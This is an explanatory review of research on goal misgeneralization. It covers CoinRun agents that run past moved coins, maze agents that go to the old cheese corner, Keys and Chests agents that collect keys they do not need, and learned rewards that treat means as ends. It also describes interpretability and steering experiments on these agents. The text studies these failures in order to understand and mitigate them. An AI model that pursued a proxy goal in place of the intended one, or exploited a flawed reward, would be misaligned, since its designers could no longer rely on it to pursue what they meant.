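Agents learn CoinRun by *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes moves that lead to reward more likely. The agents described here have two outputs on top of a shared network. The *actor* gives a probability for each possible move, such as running right or jumping, and the agent picks its move at random with these probabilities. The *critic* estimates future reward. If the coin is worth 1, the estimate for a situation *s* should be

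*V*(*s*) = E[0.999ᵀ]

where *T* is the number of steps until the agent gets the coin, and the term counts as 0 if it never does. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 0.90.

During training, the critic's estimates help to judge the actor's moves. In its simplest form, the score for a move from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r* is

*r* + 0.999*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

If jumping over a monster raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.90, the score is about 0.10, and training makes that jump more likely. The critic isn't used to choose moves when the trained agent plays, so the actor can learn to move toward something other than what the critic gives a high value.

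### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In 2020, researchers studied the internals of a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They estimated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the critic's output by averaging slopes, as Marks and colleagues later did for the nurse classifier, and grouped the contributions into a few features. They labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Coins usually raised the critic's estimate, and enemies usually lowered it.

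To check two of the labels, the researchers permanently ablated one direction at a time. They edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the direction for buzzsaws or, in a second version, the direction for enemies moving left. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage of levels it lost to each hazard.

| | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
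|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws and left its other skills intact, so the agent does use that feature to dodge them. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%.)

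In the last row, the buzzsaws are invisible, so the agent gets no information about them. The edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before it began to damage other abilities. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to mistake the feature for the agent's only buzzsaw detector.

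The researchers did not try the same edit on the coin feature. The result would have been hard to interpret in the ordinary game, because an agent that always runs right reaches the coin whether or not it detects it.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the far right. They sometimes bumped into the coin on the way, but often ran straight past it.

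This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct, since the agents earned it only by collecting coins. But running to the end of the level was a perfect *proxy* for collecting the coin, meaning an aim that matched the intended goal throughout training but could differ from it later.

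An agent can also fail because it loses its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), a later version of the work, gives the example of a CoinRun agent that can no longer play properly when the contrast of its images is altered. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would be enough to make it succeed. This definition is not limited to reinforcement learning, so it would also cover an image classifier that looks for snow instead of wolves.

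Under both definitions, a "goal" is a description that predicts what the agent does, and the agent need not contain anything like a plan or a wish to reach the end. Koch and colleagues also tried to measure whether an agent is goal-directed. They compared how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some goal with how probable it would be for a simple device that only reacts to the square in front of it. On artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments, so the judgement for CoinRun is based on the agent's behaviour.

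### Coins collected by accident

The rate at which an agent collects the moved coin is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for an agent with the usual training. This small advantage could come entirely from dodging monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

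Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 games stayed almost the same, so seeing the coin did not help the agent reach it. The score would miss any reaction that did not change how often the agent got the coin, such as a brief pause. This is the kind of counterfactual needed for the phone photos, but it is cleaner because a game can omit the coin without leaving traces of retouching.

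### A wall the agent could walk through

To test whether the coin raised the critic's value estimate even though the actor ignored it, Koch and colleagues compared the average estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Averages could hide a small effect, or effects that are positive on some images and negative on others, but these results rule out a strong general preference for coins.

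The team also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes stood out too, so the coin's role would have been unclear from the maps alone.

They then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 games and ran on through it every time. (If its true stopping rate were above about 2.6%, the probability of seeing no stops in 114 games would be less than 5%.) In a typical game, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been aiming for the place where that estimate was highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

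| | Coin in the middle | End wall | Beyond the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Collect it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Critic | No clear effect on its estimate | Highest estimate | Lower estimate |
| Actor | Runs past it | Runs through it | Keeps running right |

The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Ordinary levels could not have revealed this difference, because the agent could go no further than the wall. Because the two can differ, someone who infers an agent's goal from its critic may get the wrong one. Koch and colleagues point out that even if a critic had learned to value the coin, the actor might not pursue it.

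### What the coin feature left open

The published 2020 agent also ran past coins that had been moved, even though it had a feature labelled "coin" that raised its critic's estimate. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report this test in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the team's first post about the work (jbkjr is Koch's username).

They also repeated the 2020 analysis on these levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no feature responded to coins alone. Some features responded to coins and buzzsaws, or to coins and coloured ground. Whether the network detected a coin seemed to depend on what surrounded it.

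In a comment on the post, one of the 2020 researchers agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level and not the coin, but gave several reasons for caution about the analysis of its features. One was that features can be mislabeled, because pictures of a feature's strongest examples can make a small response to coins look like its main purpose. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 5 for an end wall and by 1 for a coin. In ordinary levels, the two appear together, so the strongest examples all score 6 and show a coin. Someone might well call this a coin feature, but a coin in the middle of a level would activate it only a fifth as strongly as an end wall without a coin. The commenter had noticed something similar in a feature for buzzsaws or platforms. Its strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

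The coin may lose its effect on the critic because the network detects it less well, uses it less, or both. The effect is roughly the feature's activation multiplied by the critic's sensitivity to it. For example, an activation of 3 and a sensitivity of 2 percentage points would raise the critic's estimate by 6 points in an ordinary level. If the same coin raises it by only 2 points after the move, the activation may have dropped to 1, which would mean the network is worse at detecting the coin there. Or the activation may still be 3 and the sensitivity may have dropped to ⅔, which would mean the network encodes the coin just as well but uses it less. The commenter expected a mixture of the two. Recording the activations in both kinds of level would help separate them.

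The post also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effects, so it might have left out a coin feature with a weak but real effect.

Finally, the two studies used different versions of the game. The 2020 agent trained on the original version, which draws two grey squares in the corner of the image to show the character's speed. The levels with moved coins came from a later version without the squares. The 2020 coin feature also responded strongly to one of these squares when the character was running right at full speed, so removing them could have changed the feature's activation even if the coin had not moved. This weakens the comparison of features but does not affect the main result, because Koch and colleagues' own agents trained and played on the later version.

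Even a perfect analysis of ordinary levels could not have shown how much the coin mattered. The 2020 researchers gave an example. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall.

| Points for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin only | Wall only |
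|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three are equally accurate in training, and a large positive contribution from the coin may only cancel a negative contribution from the wall. Koch and colleagues' critic behaved most like the one in the last row.

### Why running right won

Koch and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to run right because it is simple in terms of actions. To follow the coin, a network has to find a small object in the image and work out how to reach it.

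Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically which cues agents follow. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. They gave each object a score, much like the feature strengths in the experiment with Spanish code and English prose. The scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent even though they had never had to choose during training.

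Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach yellow gems preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Agents trained on one object and then another also tended to keep favouring features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object.

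A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent reaches an object with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*c* + *h*)))

where *c* is the value it places on the object's colour and *h* the value it places on the shape. Training raises *h* in proportion to the slope of *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*). If *c* and *h* both start at 0, the slope is 0.25. If earlier training has already raised *c* to 4, the agent succeeds 98% of the time and the slope is only about 0.018. It therefore learns the shape about 14 times more slowly at first. Brown and Young's own method for predicting an agent's preferences also tracks a few such values through training.

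The same process may have occurred in CoinRun. Once an agent can run right and dodge obstacles, it gets the coin in nearly every training level, so paying attention to the coin would prevent few further failures.

### A few misplaced coins

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where running right fails. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The more of these levels there were, the less often the agents ran to the end without the coin. A reader of the post noted that 2% was enough to cut such failures to about a third, but that the agents died or got stuck more often. This may be because coins in awkward places are harder to reach safely.

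Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. This resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, in which a 1% rate of exceptions was enough for the network to encode the vehicle well.

Rare exceptions are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which an agent could also learn a proxy, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lies. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games learned the goal only when it differed from the proxy in about 10% of levels, while 1% was enough in the third.

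### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare exceptions can fail and propose a way to make more of them. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is in the wrong place in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right and misses every misplaced coin still averages 0.99. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop with this agent.

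Their alternative relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's own:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize it. The agent that runs right has no regret on ordinary levels and a regret of 1 on levels with a misplaced coin, so the adversary chooses only the latter. The agent can no longer get within 0.02 of the best result without going after the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and comes within a given distance of the best result in this contest, it will also come within that distance of the best average reward on any other mix of the same levels.

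In practice, the adversary stores levels with high regret and replays them, and a more advanced version also makes small changes to them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when separating levels made up 1% of the training levels, a share at which ordinary training had failed. The strongest method succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

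However, that method used a program that calculates the exact best possible reward for each level, and such programs are rarely available outside small games. The realistic substitute is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level. If the agent could earn 1 but has never earned more than 0.1, and earns 0.1 now, its estimated regret is 0 and the adversary overlooks the level. In the most complex of the three games, which has keys and chests, the more advanced adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training.

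The method also requires levels that separate the two goals. If none occurred in training, it helped only when the adversary's changes could create them. The reward must also be correct on those levels, even though designers may not have thought about them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the method on CoinRun.

### Two guesses about the reward

Armstrong and colleagues' agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no information about rewards. Their algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

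One version of the agent, called "prudent", trained to maximise the average of the two rewards. For another version, a person looked at an image typical of each hypothesis and chose the coin. This version then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
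|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Usual training | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| A person chose the hypothesis | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result more than four times better than usual training because it beats the random program by 16.20 points instead of 3.63. The gain is smaller when measured by missed coins, with the agent missing 28.3% of them compared with 40.9% after usual training.

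Part of the gain could also come from extra practice on the kind of levels used in the test, which the usual agent did not get. Giving that agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the end, would have been a useful control. The extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the new agent went back for the coin in the level where the usual agent jumped against the wall. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

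The person supplied only one bit of information. The 50 unrewarded levels were just as important, because they showed the coin away from the end of the level. As with the phone and the hand, no algorithm could have found out from ordinary levels alone which of the two to separate.

### Asking for help

An agent might instead detect an unusual situation and hand control to an expert. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using 1,000 levels with moved coins. The expert was another agent that had trained on such levels. The expert chose the move whenever the first agent was unsure, for example when none of the first agent's own moves had a high probability.

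Asking for help raised the reward, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random times worked better, perhaps because some requests came early enough to be useful. A detector for unusual activations in the agent's second-to-last layer did only about as well as asking at random.

To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, using levels with moved coins. One received the game image, and the other received only the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer. The table shows how often they asked.

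| Information available | Coin in view | No coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both did much better than asking at random. But the network that relied on the agent's activations tended to ask near ledges, where many coins happened to be, rather than when a coin appeared. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

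That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The network was trained to earn rewards, not to detect coins, and ledges were a good enough cue for earning them. A probe trained to predict whether a coin is in view would test the claim more directly. The result is also compatible with the coin feature found in a middle layer of the 2020 agent. A network can detect coins in earlier layers and discard the information before it chooses a move, and an agent that only needs to run right doesn't need to keep it.

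## The maze agent: the cheese or the corner

The CoinRun agents mostly ignored the coin once it had moved. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and some of these were less consistent. In new mazes, the same agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese had been during training.

The agent, a mouse, starts at the bottom left, sees an image of the whole maze, and gets a reward only for reaching the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents, and for the *n*th agent they always placed the cheese on a random free square within the top-right *n* × *n* squares.

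For *n* = 1, going to the corner is a perfect proxy for getting the cheese, and that agent never went out of its way for cheese elsewhere. For larger *n*, an agent that only goes to the corner often misses the cheese, so it also has to learn something about the cheese. Even so, agents still used the location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent with *n* = 5 in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every place in an image.

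### Predicting the choice

To test the agent, they put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They left out mazes without such a square and mazes with the cheese in its old region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from three distances:

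log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ − *b*₁*d*₁ − *b*₂*d*₂ − *b*₃*d*₃

Here *p* is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, *d*₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, *d*₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *d*₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted values of *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ were all positive, so increasing any of the three distances made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. The formula was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%, so the formula made a little over a third fewer errors.

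Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one point.

Mini and colleagues drew attention to *d*₃ because an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would be influenced by the number of steps to it, not the straight-line distance. The evidence for the effect of *d*₃ is weaker. The two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. In three of the 12 other agents that Mini and colleagues examined, the fitted effect of *d*₃ was zero, and in a fourth it had the opposite sign.

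### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

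This shows that the network encodes the location of the cheese. To test whether it uses these channels, the researchers replaced all 11 with their values from another maze. If the channels matter only because they encode where the cheese is, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, however different the walls are. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

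In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was elsewhere, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. We should not expect the first figure to be close to 100%, because the new location may be down the same path or somewhere the agent ignores cheese. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the agent headed for the substituted location when it was near the corner and ignored it when it was far from the corner, much as it does with real cheese.

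The 11% means the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's moves. A second measurement makes this clearer. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every free square, then repeated the test with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
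| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. But on average, about 70% of their effect remained when it didn't change. This average probably understates the role of location, because most squares are in corridors, where the best move is the same for many cheese locations. The measurement at decision squares is more relevant to the agent's choice. Still, neither result fits the hypothesis that these channels convey only the cheese's location.

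### Redirecting the agent with one activation

The researchers next tried to control the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

*P* = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/*t*)

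where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities of the *t* moves on the direct route to the target. *P* is a kind of average probability per step, so it allows comparisons between long and short routes. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. The difference is larger than it looks, because it applies at every step. With these probabilities, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a single wrong move 1.3% of the time in one case and 2.6% in the other. It might also arrive after a detour, which *P* does not count.

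The agent was easiest to redirect to squares near its usual route to the top right, which it would often have visited anyway. But the edits also made it more likely to reach squares far from that route, so they did affect where it went.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other circuits for finding cheese, outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, especially since zeroing channel 55 only slightly reduced cheese-seeking. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report that result in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post about the same project. But the edits also imitated cheese only crudely. Real cheese changes a whole patch of activations in each channel, and the channels' 16 × 16 grid doesn't line up exactly with a maze of up to 25 × 25 squares. A better test for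 other circuits would copy all 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target square and compare the result with moving the cheese.

A reader of the post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation rather than just its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that draws the agent towards a target, and that this part includes the signal for the target's location. Under either description, the experiments show that the network encodes the location in these channels and uses it to choose moves.

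### The cheese vector and the corner vector

The team also tried steering with all 32,768 activations at once. The *cheese vector* is the difference between the activations *a* with and without cheese in an otherwise identical maze, with the mouse at the start:

*v* = *a*(cheese) − *a*(no cheese)

At each step, the researchers replace the mouse's activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where α is 1 to add the vector and −1 to subtract it.

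At the starting square, subtracting *v* gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. The activations differ on other squares, so the same subtraction isn't guaranteed to work there, but it usually did. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent incoherent instead, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the network.

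For the *corner vector*, the researchers opened up a maze so that the mouse could reach a square higher in the top right:

*w* = *a*(opened maze) − *a*(original maze)

Adding the corner vector *w* drew the agent towards the top-right corner. In a follow-up post, Turner reports that a corner vector from one maze often worked in another, and that in some mazes it still worked at several times the usual strength, although adding too much destroyed the agent's behaviour. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

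The reverse operations had almost no effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Turner could not explain this, but one possibility is that the vectors change what the network detects in the maze. If the network already detects the cheese, strengthening that signal may make no difference. Subtracting the corner vector would also have nothing to remove if the network detects no path to the extreme corner.

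Suppose later layers respond to changes in a signal *c* only between 0 and 1, so any value below 0 has the same effect as 0 and any value above 1 has the same effect as 1. The table shows the signal before and after each operation, with the later layers' response in brackets.

| Signal | Before | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese is here | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Path to the corner | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | −1 (0) |

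This reproduces the asymmetry. It also explains why the cheese vector usually transferred to another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. If subtracting the vector removed a general attraction to cheese, the location should not matter. After the subtraction, the agent behaved in several mazes as it did with no cheese, though in a few it did not.

The redirection experiments also fit this explanation, since the researchers succeeded by adding a signal for cheese to mazes that had none. One result doesn't fit. Adding the cheese vector to the agent trained with *n* = 6 did increase cheese-seeking in the maze Turner tried, so that agent's response had not reached a ceiling. A good further test would be to subtract the corner vector in mazes with an open path to the corner, where the subtraction should work if the explanation is right.

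### Does the agent have two goals?

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that different situations activate. Its behaviour supports this in the limited sense used for CoinRun, where a goal is a description that predicts what an agent does. "Go to the cheese" predicts some of its paths and "go to the top right" predicts others. In some mazes the agent goes to neither place, and neither description predicts those paths.

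The steering experiments are weaker evidence for two separate goals, because a single fixed rule could produce the same results. A reader of Turner's post proposed such a rule. Let *x* and *y* be a square's distance from the left and bottom edges, and suppose the agent heads for the reachable square with the highest value of

*x* + *y* + 10 (if the cheese is there)

Suppose the best square without cheese is at (18, 16), which scores 34, and the cheese is at (13, 13), which scores 36. The agent goes for the cheese. If the cheese vector hides the cheese, its square scores only 26, and the agent heads for the top right instead. It also heads there if the corner vector makes (24, 24) look reachable, because that square scores 48, or if the cheese is moved to (10, 10), where it scores only 30. The agent uses the same rule to choose in all four cases.

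The rule is too simple because it ignores the number of steps to the cheese. But it shows that changing an agent's behaviour with a vector labelled "cheese" or "corner" doesn't prove that the agent has a separate goal for each. One could also call the rule's two parts two goals, and the experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions.

The internal evidence is also stronger for the cheese than for the corner. The researchers found channels that track the cheese and showed that the agent uses them. They found no such channels for the corner, only a vector that may represent an open path.

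Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, do not resolve the question either, because they show which pixels matter but not whether those pixels attract the agent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) made such maps for the maze agent in a few hand-built mazes. In one, the map highlighted the area near the cheese while the agent moved away from it, towards the top right. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was using the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese, but when they started it in the corner, the probability that it would move towards the cheese was below 10%.

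### Two mazes that differ by one wall

In a later analysis, a researcher looked for the agent's choice near the end of the network. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Activations that were the same in both mazes could not indicate which way to go.

In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the way to the cheese was up and 1.9 when it was to the right. In other mazes with the cheese in its training region, a total above 30 almost always meant that the mouse should go up. Someone who studied only such mazes might label the channel "the cheese is up".

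When the cheese was outside its training region, the label was usually wrong. If the total was above 30 at a decision square, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but the cheese was usually the other way. Channel 73 behaved similarly for moves to the right. When its total was high, the agent went right in 98% of cases in both kinds of maze. The cheese was to the right in 98% of cases when it lay in its training region, but in only 33% when it lay elsewhere. The last layers responded to the channel in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the channel followed the route to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

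The researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent then found the cheese in 52.3% of them, up from 40.1%.

The improvement confirms that the channel pushes the agent up, but not that it represents the corner as a goal. The agent starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, and any edit that weakened upward moves might help. The same edit would probably make the agent worse at reaching cheese at the top. The channel also comes just before the layers that choose the move, so it may carry the result of a choice the network has already made. The comparison therefore narrows down where to look for the choice but doesn't show how the network makes it.

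### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent with a yellow diagonal line in place of the cheese. They put the line in random places, so the agent couldn't learn to go to a fixed location. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

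Colour and shape are both properties of the line, not context like the corner, and nothing in the training mazes favours either cue. The agent's choice is a mistake only if its designers meant it to collect lines.

The 89% also overstates the preference for colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that shrinking the image for the agent erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If these losses are independent, an agent with no preference that goes to whatever it can see would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes. That makes 65% a fairer baseline than 50%, though the original result is still well above it.

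Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The explanation they propose is that the agents receive separate images for red, green and blue light, and that yellow consists of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

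| Object | Red image | Green image |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line in either the red or the green image. Suppose it learns to use only the green one. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it sees only the gem and goes to it, so it appears to prefer colour. Given a yellow gem and a green line, it sees both, and the line looks exactly like the one from training. If it goes to the line, it appears to prefer shape, even though it still uses only the green image.

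To check this, the researchers had agents choose between a red line and a green line. On black backgrounds, roughly equal numbers preferred each. An agent's preference in this test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The choice of image therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears only in the red image, so these agents could learn only from that image. They still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which also remains unexplained.

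Brown and Young's maze agents usually favoured shape. The cross influenced them more than any other shape or colour, and black influenced them least. A general rule that agents prefer colour, or that they prefer shape, would therefore be too simple.

The random seed can also matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one agent both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and navigated competently. Someone who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of seeing this behaviour.

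## Keys that open nothing: means mistaken for goals

The corner of the maze was only where the cheese used to be, but in Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents pursued keys, which they needed to earn their reward. This maze contains keys and locked chests. An agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

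The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the top right corner, which show what it is already carrying.

An agent that collects *k* keys in a maze with *c* chests can open at most

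min(*k*, *c*)

of them. In training, the keys always ran out first, so each extra key was worth one more chest. In a test maze with three chests and six keys, the last three keys are worth nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because this happens more often than opening chests. The mistake also costs little. Rewards lose value as slowly as in CoinRun, so a detour of 50 steps for a spare key makes the last chest worth only about 5% less.

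Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that rare exceptions were not enough for ordinary training in two games, including Keys and Chests. Most of their Keys and Chests levels had three keys and ten chests, and the exceptions had ten keys and three chests.

### Why removing the key is not enough

Deleting the hand from a photo of a phone tests whether a classifier uses the hand, because the right answer stays the same. But deleting a key from a maze with a locked chest changes what the agent should do, so the agent will take a different route whether it pursues chests or keys. Ablating everything the network encodes about keys would also harm both kinds of agent. They behave differently only when a key has no use, for example when the agent already carries enough keys.

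The critic's estimates have the same problem. If a key lets the agent open a chest worth 1 ten steps later, a correct critic values holding the key at 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, which is almost as much as the chest, although the key itself earns nothing. Picking up the key raises the critic's estimate, so training reinforces picking it up even without a reward.

A reward function can also confuse means and ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions learned from people's choices. People often choose a situation for what they expect to follow from it, so the learned reward *r̂* may mix the true reward *r* with the value *V* of what comes later. Up to scaling,

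*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

where β measures the confusion. They prove that in a simple environment even a small β can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Suppose an agent waits 100 steps on average to reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point before moving on to a goal worth 20. The agent then returns to the start. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward instead gives 1 point for the stepping stone, a cycle earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 point per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there, losing 1 point per step under the true reward.

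Marklund and colleagues mention a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward function gave it reward for being on the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the reward was correct, so the agent's preference for keys came from the training mazes.

### A language model and a useless key

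*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model also goes after keys it does not need. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text, with letters for the agent, the goal, the key and the door. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, reasoning in writing before each move.

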